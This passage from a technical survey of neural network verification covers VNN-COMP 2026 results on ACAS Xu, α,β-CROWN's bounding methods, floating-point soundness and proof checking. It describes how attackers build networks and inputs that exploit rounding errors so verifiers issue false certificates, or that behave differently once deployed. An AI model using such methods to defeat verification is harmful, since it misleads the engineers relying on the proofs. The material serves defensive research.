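In 2020, each team ran its own tool and reported the results. Since 2021, the organizers have run all the tools. Every tool reads the network from an ONNX file and the property from a VNN-LIB file, so all of them work on the same problem. The tools run on rented Amazon machines of roughly equal cost. In 2026, teams could choose 64 virtual processors without a graphics card (GPU), or fewer processors with one.

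Under the 2026 scoring rules, a correct verdict within the time limit (116 seconds for an ACAS Xu instance) earns 10 points, whether the property holds or not. A wrong verdict loses 150 points, and "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing. A guess therefore raises the expected score only if it has more than a 93.75% chance of being right. The organizers then scale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, which gives ACAS Xu the same weight as benchmarks with far larger networks.

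In 2021, the fastest tool on an instance received two extra points and the second fastest received one, as Bak and colleagues describe. The penalty for a wrong verdict was only 100 points then, and a violation that simple attacks could find was worth one point. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the organizers dropped the time bonus in 2025, so a team no longer gains points by proving an ACAS Xu property in one second instead of 100.

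Teams must fix their tools' settings before the organizers publish the final test problems (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022, *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*). This makes tuning harder on benchmarks with new random instances each year, but not on ACAS Xu, whose networks and properties have been public since 2017.

The scoring also gives a lucky guess the same points as a proof. SobolBox, one of the 2026 entrants, samples the network at many points, searches for the extreme outputs and answers "holds" if the range it finds contains no violation. Its developer states that these answers are not sound. On ACAS Xu it gave 115 of them without a penalty and earned 1,150 points for them.

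### When tools first solved all 186

In the 2021 competition, VeriNet and nnenum each solved all but one instance. In 2023, nnenum solved all 186 outside the competition, in a test by Duong and colleagues that allowed 15 minutes per instance. Tools solved all 186 in the competition itself by 2025 at the latest. Kaulen and colleagues report that nnenum, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN did so that year. PyRAT solved 185 and CORA 183.

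Two of those three, nnenum and NeuralSAT, solved fewer instances in 2026, with 183 each. Each proved all 139 properties that hold but missed three violations. The 2025 and 2026 reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code, so the difference in its results may come from chance or the test set-up. A gap of two or three instances between tools is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

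### How α,β-CROWN computes its bounds

α,β-CROWN came first overall in both 2025 and 2026. It descends from both lines of work on symbolic bounds. Huan Zhang, who led the development of CROWN, also co-leads the α,β-CROWN team. The 2021 team included Shiqi Wang and Suman Jana, who had also worked on ReluVal and Neurify.

#### α: adjustable slopes

Like CROWN, the tool substitutes backwards from the output, but the slope of each unstable neuron's lower line is adjustable:

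$$\alpha_i z_i \;\le\; h_i \;\le\; \frac{u_i\,(z_i-l_i)}{u_i-l_i}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_i \le 1 .$$

CROWN sets each αᵢ to 0 or 1 with a fixed rule based only on the neuron's own range, but the best slope also depends on how the rest of the network uses the neuron. For example, a network that computes max(0, x) − x/2 for x between −1 and 1 has a true minimum of 0. Replacing max(0, x) with its lower bound αx gives (α − ½)x, whose minimum is −|α − ½|. Slopes of 0 and 1 therefore both give a bound of −0.5, while a slope of ½ gives the true minimum of 0.

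α,β-CROWN finds such slopes by gradient ascent. It computes how the bound would change if each αᵢ changed slightly, moves all the slopes a small step in the direction that raises the bound, and repeats. In the example, at α = 1 the formula is smallest at x = −1, where it equals ½ − α, so the first step lowers α. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the tool can stop at any time without losing soundness.

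The slopes also affect the ranges lᵢ and uᵢ of neurons in later layers, and α,β-CROWN can optimize these ranges together with the output bound. According to Bak and colleagues, the resulting bound can then be tighter than one from a typical linear program, which keeps the ranges fixed.

#### β: multipliers for splits

Neurify passes the constraint from each neuron split, zᵢ ≥ 0 or zᵢ ≤ 0, to a linear programming solver. α,β-CROWN instead adds these constraints to the bound with multipliers βᵢ ≥ 0. Let g be the output's lower formula, A the neurons that the branch makes active and I those it makes inactive. For splits in the first hidden layer, the output f on this branch satisfies

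$$f(x) \;\ge\; \min_{x' \in B}\Big( g(x') \;-\; \sum_{i\in A}\beta_i z_i(x') \;+\; \sum_{i\in I}\beta_i z_i(x') \Big).$$

At any point in the branch, the added terms are zero or negative, so they cannot push the bound above the true minimum. Elsewhere in the box they can be positive, which raises the formula at points the branch excludes. The minimum over the whole box is then often higher, and computing it still takes only a sum of absolute values. For neurons in later layers, zᵢ is not a linear formula in the inputs, so the tool adds each neuron's term when backward substitution reaches that neuron, then substitutes the term further back with everything else.

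The example from Neurify's poster shows the effect. In the branch where 2x − 3y ≥ 0, the output is 3x + y, with x and y between 0 and 1. Ignoring the constraint gives an upper bound of 4, and Neurify's solver finds 3.67. For an upper bound the signs are reversed, so α,β-CROWN adds β(2x − 3y) and gets

$$(3+2\beta)\,x + (1-3\beta)\,y .$$

The largest value over the box is 4 − β when β is at most ⅓, and 3 + 2β when β is larger. The best choice, β = ⅓, gives 3.67, the same value the solver finds. Gradient steps adjust the βs and αs together. If a branch contains no input, suitable multipliers can raise the lower bound without limit, which closes the branch.

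#### Many subproblems at once

The main advantage over a solver is that all these steps are matrix multiplications. The subproblems share the network's weights and differ only in their ranges, slopes and multipliers, so a GPU can process large batches of them at once. A GPU does little to speed up simplex pivots, because they run one after another.

The tool can also verify small networks with mixed-integer programming, which treats each neuron's state as a yes-or-no variable. In 2025, its developers added Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of a subproblem that cannot contain a counterexample. They report that it more than halved the problem size and running time on one group of control problems.

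α,β-CROWN can bisect inputs as well as split neurons. On ACAS Xu, with only five inputs, it probably bisects inputs. In that case there are no split constraints for β to handle, and its speed comes from the optimized slopes, the batches and a fast search for counterexamples.

### The 2026 results

Ladner and colleagues give these results for the 186 ACAS Xu instances:

| Tool | Holds | Violated | Solved | Wrong | Points |
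|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 186 | 0 | 1,860 |
| Vibecheck | 139 | 47 | 186 | 0 | 1,860 |
| PyRAT | 139 | 47 | 186 | 0 | 1,860 |
| CORA | 137 | 47 | 184 | 0 | 1,840 |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 44 | 183 | 0 | 1,830 |
| Bright | 133 | 46 | 179 | 0 | 1,790 |
| NNV | 130 | 47 | 177 | 0 | 1,770 |
| nnenum | 139 | 44 | 183 | 1 | 1,680 |
| SobolBox | 115 | 42 | 157 | 0 | 1,570 |
| ACT | 132 | 46 | 178 | 3 | 1,330 |
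| n2v | 80 | 38 | 118 | 0 | 1,180 |
| SuperSimple | 54 | 38 | 92 | 0 | 920 |
| Agate | 85 | 0 | 85 | 46 | −6,050 |

PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, uses zonotopes and bisects the inputs of small networks. Agate is an unfinished tool by a single developer, who attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid. The penalty for a wrong verdict is large enough that nnenum, which gave one, ranks below NNV, which solved six fewer instances.

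#### Vibecheck, written with an AI coding tool

Vibecheck came second overall with 2,278.6 of a possible 2,400 points, behind α,β-CROWN with 2,344.0. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software that a person describes and an AI system writes.

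It combines most of the methods covered so far: bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and slopes optimized as in α-CROWN. Its developers describe its GPU-based branch and bound as "maybe new". In the regular track, the main part of the competition, it solved 3,108 of 3,373 instances, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN. It received no penalties, while α,β-CROWN received one.

Bak also created nnenum, which dates from 2020 and came eleventh in 2026. Vibecheck is therefore good evidence that AI tools can now build a competitive verifier from published methods, at least with an expert in charge. Bak also helps organize the competition, so few people know its benchmarks better. The absence of penalties is limited evidence of soundness, because a tool loses points for a false "holds" only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

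#### SuperSimple and the value of splitting

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University built SuperSimple as a minimal baseline. It looks for a counterexample by following gradients, then tries to prove the property, first with CROWN bounds and then with α-CROWN bounds. It never splits, so it returns "unknown" if the α-CROWN bounds are inconclusive.

SuperSimple solved 92 instances, including 38 of the 47 violations, so a plain gradient attack can find about four fifths of the violations. It did worse on proofs, completing 54 of 139, all of them on φ3 and φ4, where the input boxes are small. It proved φ1 on none of the 45 networks. Most ACAS Xu proofs therefore still need splitting, even with the best fast bounds of 2026.

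SuperSimple's running times suggest that adjusting the slopes nearly quadrupled its number of proofs, from 14 to 54. Fourteen proofs took about 6.5 seconds, and the other 40 took 9.5 to 9.8 seconds. The faster proofs presumably needed only CROWN, while the slower ones also needed α-CROWN.

### φ1 from 2018 to 2026

Ladner and colleagues number the ACAS Xu instances without naming their properties, but the order is clear from the verdicts. The first 45 instances all hold, which matches φ1. In the third and fourth groups of 45, the only violations are at the positions of N(1,7), N(1,8) and N(1,9), the three networks known to violate φ3 and φ4.

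Adding up the first 45 times gives each tool's total for φ1, which the table compares with the times published in 2018:

| Tool | Hardware | φ1, total seconds | Compared with PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex, 2018 | probably 1 core | ≥443,561 | ≥6,000 |
| ReluVal, 2018 | 8 or 16 cores | 14,603 | 200 |
| Neurify, 2018 | 8 cores | 459 | 6.3 |
| nnenum, 2026 | 64 virtual processors | 491 | 6.7 |
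| Vibecheck, 2026 | 32 virtual processors, GPU | 186 | 2.5 |
| PyRAT, 2026 | 32 virtual processors, GPU | 73 | 1 |

PyRAT took 1.6 seconds per network on average. It took about five minutes for all 186 instances, while Reluplex needed more than ten days for the 166 it solved in 2017.

The organizers measure each tool's startup time on tiny networks and subtract it from the 2026 times. PyRAT takes 7.5 seconds to start, so running it afresh for each of the 45 networks would take about 410 seconds in total, close to Neurify's 459.

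#### How much is hardware?

Hardware could account for the whole sixfold gain over Neurify on φ1. PyRAT's machine has 32 virtual processors, which normally means 16 physical cores, twice as many as Neurify had. The machine's GPU can also do tens of times as much arithmetic per second as an eight-core server from 2018, although it isn't clear how much PyRAT used the GPU on such small networks. Hardware can't account for the whole gain over Reluplex, because a factor of 60 would remain even if the newer machine were a hundred times as fast.

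φ2 shows a much larger gain that hardware can't explain. On the 36 networks of the 2017 selection, PyRAT took 74 seconds, while Neurify had needed 16,492 for those networks or for 34 of them. PyRAT was therefore at least 220 times as fast on φ2, on the same machine that gave it only a sixfold advantage on φ1. Nearly all these networks violate φ2, so most of the difference probably comes from better searches for counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found most of the violations in about a third of a second each.

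On φ4, PyRAT was almost no faster than Neurify, taking about 50 seconds for 45 networks, compared with Neurify's 55 seconds for 42. PyRAT took about one second on nearly every φ4 instance, however easy it was, so most of that time is probably fixed overhead. nnenum, which uses no GPU, took less than 0.4 seconds on most of these instances. On φ3, nnenum took 17 seconds and PyRAT took 53.

On networks as small as those in ACAS Xu, algorithms with good bounds and well-chosen splits matter more than hardware such as a GPU. The best evidence is that DPNeurifyFV solved 178 of the 180 instances of φ1 to φ4 in 53 seconds on one thread in 2022. PyRAT needed about 270 seconds for all 180.

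All the 2026 comparisons are rough, because teams had no reason to optimize their tools for speed. NeuralSAT took 11 to 14 seconds for most properties that hold, even where other tools finished in a fraction of a second. It may search for counterexamples for a fixed time before it attempts a proof.

### The hardest instances

Two proofs of φ2 stand out. These are the times in seconds, with a dash where the tool did not solve the instance:

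| Tool | φ2 on N(3,3) | φ2 on N(4,2) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 12.9 | 3.9 |
| PyRAT | 13.1 | 25.4 |
| Vibecheck | 18.1 | 8.1 |
| NeuralSAT | 43.0 | 14.3 |
| nnenum | 67.0 | 67.9 |
| CORA | – | 29.1 |

No other tool solved either one. Together, they took 40% of PyRAT's time on φ2. They are very likely the two instances that DPNeurifyFV left undecided, since it found every violation of φ1 to φ4 and failed to complete two proofs.

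Which network takes longer depends on the tool. PyRAT took almost twice as long on N(4,2) as on N(3,3), but α,β-CROWN took less than a third as long on N(4,2) as on N(3,3). A tool's times can also change between versions. nnenum proved φ2 on N(4,2) in 6.4 seconds in 2021 but took ten times as long in 2026.

φ6 was the next hardest property to prove. It took PyRAT 10.3 seconds and nnenum 36.4, and it was the only other instance that CORA failed to solve.

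The hardest violations to find were those of φ2 on N(1,5) and N(5,3) and of φ7, the only three that NeuralSAT missed. The difficulty depends heavily on the search method. For φ2 on N(5,3), CORA took 44.5 seconds and α,β-CROWN about half a second. For φ7, α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds, while ReluVal took more than two and a half hours.

### A saturated benchmark and its successors

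ACAS Xu no longer separates the best verifiers. Three tools had perfect scores in 2025 and three in 2026, and without a time bonus they are tied. The benchmark still separates the weaker tools, which solved between 85 and 184 instances in 2026. It is also useful for testing a new tool, because the verdicts are well established and most instances take seconds.

The competition's networks and properties became larger and more complex every year from 2020 to 2022, according to *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023). The largest network in 2026 has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 instances on that network, so size alone no longer stops the best tools. It solved only 38 of 60 instances on a set of image classifiers that Kaulen had selected for a wide range of difficulty.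 That set included instances on which α,β-CROWN had already timed out.

#### ReluSplitter

Researchers have also made harder problems out of ACAS Xu itself. ReluSplitter, by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more unstable neurons. A simple identity shows why this is possible. If a neuron's input z is always positive, the ReLU leaves it unchanged, and for any number t,

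$$z = t + \max(0,\, z-t) - \max(0,\, t-z).$$

Suppose z ranges from 1 to 3 and t is 2. The original neuron is stable, so a verifier can carry its formula forward exactly. The two new neurons each receive a value between −1 and 1, so they are unstable. If a verifier encloses each one between Neurify's parallel lines, it can bound z only between z − 0.5 and z + 0.5, although the function hasn't changed.

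The ReluSplitter benchmark applies this kind of rewriting to instances from ACAS Xu and three sets of image networks, and gives the rewritten instances three times as long as the originals. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 171 of 220 instances, PyRAT 77 and nnenum 24. The 2026 version has 120 instances:

| Tool | Solved, of 120 |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 120 |
| Vibecheck | 120 |
| NeuralSAT | 108 |
| ACT | 108 |
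| PyRAT | 94 |
| Bright | 82 |
| NNV | 57 |
| SuperSimple | 52 |
| n2v | 33 |

The organizers changed the set between the two years, so the improvement may come partly from easier instances, but the two leading tools had already reached the maximum score. PyRAT's lower score shows that a perfect result on ACAS Xu does not guarantee one on this mixed set. It is unclear from the scores whether PyRAT failed on the rewritten ACAS Xu networks or only on the image networks.

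#### Isomorphic and monotonic ACAS Xu

Two more sets, new in 2026, use a revised property format in which a single property can describe several networks, or several runs of one network. Each set has 50 instances. Ladner and colleagues do not describe the sets, but judging by their names, the isomorphic set probably tests whether two networks with the same structure behave alike, and the monotonic set whether an output always rises or falls with some input.

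| Tool | Isomorphic: holds | Isomorphic: violated | Monotonic: violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 46 | 4 | 50 |
| PyRAT | 40 | 0 | 50 |
| Vibecheck | 34 | 4 | 50 |
| CORA | 28 | 4 | 47 |
| NNV | – | – | 50 |

The three tools that tied on the original benchmark get different results on the isomorphic set. If that set does compare two networks, the difference is probably due to the dependency problem again, because a verifier that bounds the networks separately ignores that they receive the same input.

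The monotonic set is much less informative. Every instance is violated, so a tool can get full marks without proving anything.

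## Rounding errors and how verdicts are checked

A verifier with a perfect competition score may still have given wrong verdicts, because the score means only that no other tool refuted them. Verifiers are complicated programs that may contain bugs, and rounding can also cause errors. The soundness proofs for symbolic intervals assume exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds the result of almost every operation.

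### How rounding breaks a bound

Wang and colleagues illustrate the danger with a neuron whose true range is 0.00000001 to 0.00000002, on a computer that keeps only seven decimal places. Both ends round to 0. If the next layer multiplies the neuron by 1,000, the computed range is still 0, but the true range is 0.00001 to 0.00002. The computed range then contains none of the possible values, so the verifier could "prove" a false property.

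The example simplifies how floating-point numbers work. They keep a fixed number of significant digits, about seven in the 32-bit format, so a computer can store 0.00000001. The loss occurs when the computer adds that number to a much larger one. In 32-bit arithmetic, 1 + 0.00000001 gives 1, and then subtracting 1 leaves 0. Neurons add many positive and negative terms, so such small losses are common.

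ReluVal avoids the problem by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which is called *outward rounding*. In the example, the range becomes [0, 0.0000001], and multiplying by 1,000 gives [0, 0.0001]. This range is wider than necessary but contains the true range. Wang and colleagues found 32-bit numbers precise enough for the ACAS Xu properties.

Rounding a formula's coefficients takes more care than rounding a single number. Raising a coefficient from 0.333 to 0.34 raises the formula's value when the input is positive but lowers it when the input is negative, which can make an upper bound invalid. A verifier can avoid this by adding the largest possible rounding error to the formula's constant. Wang and colleagues write that ReluVal rounds every new symbolic interval outward, but they don't explain how it handles negative inputs, such as the angles in ACAS Xu.

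Few other tools take such precautions. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, credit two methods by Singh and colleagues, including DeepPoly, with tracking rounding errors, but note that most fast verifiers ignored these errors. Of the 13 tools that Ladner and colleagues describe in their 2026 competition report, only PyRAT is described as floating-point sound, and only when it runs on a CPU. In the competition it was assigned a machine with a GPU, so the claim may not cover its results there.

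### The two disputed networks

Wang and colleagues left N(4,2) and N(5,3) out of their φ2 comparison because they believed neither network violates the property. Later results indicate that N(5,3) does violate it, but N(4,2) does not.

In the 2026 results, φ2 holds on N(4,2) (instance 73) and is violated on N(5,3) (instance 83). Six tools proved that it holds on N(4,2), as VeriNet and nnenum had in 2021, and none found a valid counterexample. At least five tools found a counterexample on N(5,3), and the organizers checked the counterexamples by running the network on the submitted inputs.

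Reluplex's original totals match this reading. Katz and colleagues tested 36 networks and reported one proof of φ2 and 35 violations. The 2026 results for the same networks are two proofs, on N(3,3) and N(4,2), and 34 violations, so Reluplex seems to have been wrong on one network. If Wang and colleagues had been right about both, there would be only 33 violations.

They may have run N(5,3) on the point that Reluplex returned, seen no violation there, and concluded that none existed. But a false counterexample at one point doesn't rule out violations at others. If ReluVal itself reported that φ2 holds on N(5,3), it was unsound despite its outward rounding. The paper doesn't say whether ReluVal reported this.

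### Attacks on the verifier's arithmetic

Jia and Rinard showed that an attacker can exploit rounding errors deliberately. Their first target was MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns the problem into a mixed-integer program and passes it to Gurobi. They trained small image classifiers and attacked them in three steps:

1. Darken a test image until MIPVerify only just certifies that small changes can't alter the network's answer. Reducing the brightness factor by another ten-millionth would make the certification fail.
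2. Use MIPVerify to find the permitted change that brings the correct class closest to losing its lead.
3. Alter small patches of the resulting image by random amounts of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷, keeping each alteration that reduces the lead, until the network's computed answer changes.

The third step works because rounding errors make the computed scores fluctuate slightly, even when no ReLU changes state. The errors also depend on the software, so Jia and Rinard separately attacked five ways of computing the network's convolutional layers. They succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, 16 with handwritten digits and 66 with colour photographs. Attacks on the Winograd method, a fast GPU technique with larger rounding errors, succeeded in 32 of 64 cases, compared with 50 of 256 for the other four methods combined.

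The attacker chose these images to lie at the edge of what MIPVerify will certify. The same attack cannot break a property that holds by a margin larger than the combined rounding errors of the verifier and the network, so on ACAS Xu it threatens only properties that hold by a tiny margin.

The second target, CROWN, has looser bounds, which happened to give it some protection. It certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the darkened ones, so there were no false certificates to exploit. Jia and Rinard instead built a network that would make CROWN issue one. One of the network's two scores is always 10⁻⁷, and the other comes from a neuron that never rises above 0 in exact arithmetic. CROWN certifies that the answer cannot change, but for some inputs rounding errors lift the second score above the first. This attack succeeded with all five methods of computing the network's output.

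An obvious defence is to verify a slightly larger input region than the one claimed, or to require a minimum lead. Jia and Rinard warn that this guarantees nothing, because a malicious designer can scale up the scores and the rounding errors with them. They discuss three other remedies:

- **Exact arithmetic.** The verifier computes with fractions. This is probably too slow, and the result applies only if the network also runs in exact arithmetic.
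- **Conservative bounds.** The verifier allows for every rounding error, including those of the software that runs the network. Its developers then have to state which software the proof covers.
- **Coarser numbers.** The designer restricts activations to multiples of a step s₀ and weights to multiples of s₁, so that every exact sum is a multiple of s₀s₁. If the computed sum is off by less than half that step, rounding it to the nearest multiple restores the exact value.

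*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes a related attack that Zombori and colleagues published in 2021. The attack exploits numerical errors inside a mixed-integer programming solver, so it does not affect sound verifiers that use only bound propagation.

### Networks that behave differently once deployed

The CROWN attack shows that a verifier's verdict can be correct for the network as a function of real numbers and still be wrong for the program that computes it. Szász and colleagues distinguish *theoretical soundness*, which concerns the exact function, from *practical soundness*, which concerns the network as it actually runs. Practical soundness depends on the number format, the hardware and the order in which the computer adds numbers. That order may change from run to run on parallel hardware.

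In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the result of 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 depends on the order of operations. The format can't store 16,777,217, so adding the 1 first gives 16,777,216 again and a final result of 0. Subtracting first gives 1. A verifier that subtracts first gets the interval [1, 1], which is exactly right for real numbers but doesn't contain the 0 that a deployed network might compute. Outward rounding doesn't help, because every step of the verifier's calculation is already exact.

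A malicious designer can use such sums to control a network's behavior. Szász and colleagues built networks that change their classifications depending on the precision or the order of operations. These networks work correctly in the verifier's analysis but incorrectly on the target machine, whatever input they receive. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable, including theoretically sound ones.

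They propose making the deployment environment part of the verification problem, which they argue requires far more computation. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative, since its rounding errors have known limits. Nobody designed the ACAS Xu networks to deceive a verifier, so ordinary rounding errors are the more realistic concern there. But the tools covered so far prove properties of the mathematical function, so an engineer would still have to bound the difference between that function and the flight software.

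### Checking counterexamples

Before 2026, the competition allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small amount. This could change the correct verdict. For example, if a network outputs the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1, the property "the output is at most 1" holds. If the checker also accepts an input of 1.00001, the property is violated. One tool could then prove the original property while another received credit for refuting it.

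Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter check for 2026. The input must lie exactly within the stated limits. The organizers run the network on it with a fixed version of the ONNX Runtime software on a CPU, and ignore any output values that the tool submitted. There are three possible results:

| Output on the submitted input | Effect |
|---|---|
| Meets the counterexample condition exactly | full points, and tools that answered "holds" receive a penalty |
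| Misses it by at most 0.0001 | full points, but no penalty for tools that answered "holds" |
| Misses it by more | penalty for the tool that submitted it |

The reference run is also a floating-point computation, so the result for a point very close to the limit could differ on another machine. Using the same software each time makes the check repeatable but can't remove that ambiguity.

The check caught errors on ACAS Xu. ACT received three penalties, on φ5, φ9 and φ10. All three properties hold, so ACT must have reported violations that don't exist. nnenum received one penalty, for φ2 on N(1,5), where the property is violated. The published table counts both false proofs and invalid counterexamples as incorrect, so nnenum may have given either.

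### Testing verifiers with known answers

A false "holds" is harder to detect, because on difficult problems every tool might miss the same violation. SoundnessBench, a test set from the α,β-CROWN team, addresses this with planted counterexamples that ordinary gradient attacks are unlikely to find. The 2026 version has 60 instances on two networks:

| Tool | Holds | Violated | Wrong | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
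| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 530 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 440 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 210 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 | 140 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 140 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 | 110 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | −930 |

The counterexamples in this set are well hidden. SuperSimple's gradient attack found 38 of the 47 violations on ACAS Xu but none here. α,β-CROWN found the most counterexamples, though its developers had built the problems and knew how they were constructed. It received its only penalty of the regular track on this set and lost first place there as a result.

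NeuralSAT gave eight wrong verdicts but received no penalties on ACAS Xu, so it is risky to rely on that benchmark as a test of soundness. Again, the table doesn't separate false proofs from invalid counterexamples. The organizers plan to consider using known answers as the ground truth in future, which suggests that they still relied on submitted counterexamples in 2026.

Another set, SAT ReLU, converts 100 logical formulas, half of them solvable, into networks, so the correct verdicts follow from the formulas. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, answered all 100 correctly, while SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers and CORA gave one. A counterexample is valid only if one output is 0 or less, and any input that is not exactly 0 or 1 pushes that output above 0. Rounding may therefore explain some of the wrong answers.

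Developers can also look for errors inside a verifier. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the resulting values lie within its computed bounds. A value outside its bounds reveals a bug, even if the final verdict is right. Passing this test does not show that the bounds hold for inputs the tool did not sample.

### Proofs that another program can check

The most thorough remedy is for the verifier to produce a proof of each "holds" verdict, which a much simpler program can check without repeating the search. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) does this with a version of Marabou.

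The two-neuron network that Reluplex proved without splitting shows how such a proof works. In a counterexample, z₁ and z₂ would both have to be at least 1, but adding the equations z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = −x₁ − x₂ gives z₁ + z₂ = 0. The proof of this contradiction is the pair of multipliers (1, 1), one for each equation. The checker multiplies each equation by its multiplier, adds the resulting equations and confirms that the bounds rule out their sum. Farkas' lemma, a theorem of linear programming, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

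The bounds on z₁ and z₂ also need justification because they depend on how the ReLU works, so the proof includes a *lemma* for each bound the verifier derived from a ReLU. If the search split any neurons, the proof is a tree with the same splits and a contradiction at the end of every branch.

Marabou normally records every lemma in case it is needed later, which makes the proofs very large. Isac and colleagues shrink them in two stages. The first works backwards from each contradiction and deletes lemmas that nothing depends on. The second uses any slack in the contradiction to delete more. For example, if a sum has to be 0 but the bounds force it to be at least 2, this stage can delete lemmas that together raise that minimum by less than 2. A variant of the second stage first tries to delete lemmas that depend on many others, since the others may then become unnecessary too.

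They tested four properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, using one processor core, 16 GB of memory and a five-hour limit per instance. The first three rows below are averages over instances that every version solved. Proof size is the number of lemmas and final contradictions:

| | Original | First stage | Both stages | Both stages, variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof size | 302,021 | 59,231 | 52,890 | 53,145 |
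| Checking time | 66.4 s | 8.7 s | 7.8 s | 8.2 s |
| Verification time | 266 s | 300 s | 295 s | 288 s |
| Holds | 82 | 107 | 104 | 96 |
| Violated | 41 | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| Out of memory | 57 | 0 | 11 | 20 |
| Out of time | 0 | 29 | 21 | 20 |

Deleting unused lemmas, the first stage, brought most of the benefit. It cut proof size by 80% and prevented all the memory failures, but increased verification time by 13%. With the second stage added, the proofs were slightly smaller, but the verifier solved three fewer instances. The second stage mattered more on larger digit-recognition networks, where checking an original proof took 1,633 seconds on average, longer than the verification itself. The first stage reduced this to 456 seconds and the second to 266.

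Producing and checking proofs still takes much longer than running the fastest verifiers. Marabou took hours to produce the 82 ACAS Xu proofs, and checking them in their smallest form would take about 640 seconds, more than twice as long as PyRAT took to solve all 180 instances. The hardware differs, but the gap is large enough that an engineer would probably use a fast tool during design and produce proofs only for the final version.

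One ACAS Xu instance either failed the proof check or ran out of memory, depending on the version of Marabou. Isac and colleagues suspect numerical instability, a problem that proof checking should expose. They used Marabou's built-in checker for these tests, but a separately written one would protect better against shared bugs. Proof checking also does not solve the deployment problem, because the proof still describes the network in real arithmetic.

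The competition does not yet require proofs for "holds" verdicts, but Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal.

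## Other questions answered with symbolic intervals

A proof of φ3 shows only that one network responds acceptably at every point in one input box. Researchers have adapted the bounding methods to study whether a compressed copy of the network would do the same, how common violations are on a network that fails a property, and whether the two aircraft stay apart.

### Comparing two networks

Compressing a network, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits, can change its outputs. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) bounds this change over an input box. If every score changes by less than ε, an advisory that leads by more than 2ε in the original network also leads in the compressed one.

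If a verifier bounds each network separately and subtracts the two output ranges, it ignores the fact that both networks receive the same input. In an example from the paper, one neuron computes 1.9x₁ − 2.1x₂, which becomes 2x₁ − 2x₂ when the weights are rounded to whole numbers. With x₁ between 4 and 6 and x₂ between 1 and 5, the original expression lies in [−2.9, 9.3] and the rounded one in [−2, 10]. After the ReLU, the ranges are [0, 9.3] and [0, 10]. Subtracting the first range from the second allows a difference anywhere between −9.3 and 10.

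ReluDiff subtracts the formulas before the ReLU, which gives 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂, a value between 0.5 and 1.1. The rounded neuron's input is therefore always larger. A ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers or moves them further apart, so the difference between the outputs ranges from 0 to 1.1, and this range is exact.

The same idea works in later layers. If a weight changes from w to w′ and the neuron before it changes its output from h to h′, their product changes by

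$$w'h' - wh = w'(h'-h) + (w'-w)\,h .$$

Both terms on the right are small when the networks are similar. If the final bound is still too wide, ReluDiff bisects an input, as ReluVal does, but chooses the input with the most influence on the *difference* between the outputs.

When Paulsen and colleagues compared a network with an identical copy of itself, ReluDiff proved the two equal within any chosen tolerance in less than a second. ReluVal timed out after several hours. They then shortened the weights of the ACAS Xu networks from 32 to 16 bits and tried to prove that one score changes by less than 0.05, on scores that they describe as ranging from −0.5 to 0.5. Each problem had a limit of 30 minutes:

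| Input boxes | Problems | ReluDiff | ReluVal | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 and φ2 (same box) | 45 | 28 | 7 | 0 |
| φ3 | 42 | 42 | 24 | 6 |
| φ4 | 42 | 42 | 34 | 2 |
| φ5 to φ15 | 13 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **142** | **122** | **68** | **8** |

The published totals for ReluDiff and ReluVal are 123 and 69, each one more than the sum of its rows. On φ4, ReluDiff took 47 seconds for all 42 networks and ReluVal took more than six hours. ReluDiff checked about 66,000 boxes and ReluVal checked more than 66 million.

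ReluVal and DeepPoly were at a disadvantage because they were designed for single networks. Paulsen and colleagues had to merge each pair of networks into one that computes their difference, and DeepPoly doesn't split. But ReluDiff used the same crude concretization as ReluVal, so its advantage over ReluVal must come from tracking differences and using them to choose splits.

#### Rounding the neurons too

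Small devices often also round each neuron's output to a few bits and cap it at a maximum. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) bounds the resulting error. It encloses the ReLU, the rounding and the cap together between two parallel lines, sends one zonotope through each network and subtracts the results. A slower version adds linear constraints, much like a star set.

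They compared both versions with the symbolic method of QEBVerif, a 2023 tool that tracks differences, on ten ACAS Xu networks with 6, 8 and 10 bits. The table shows the average width of the error bounds. The radius is the permitted change to each scaled input, in units of 1/256:

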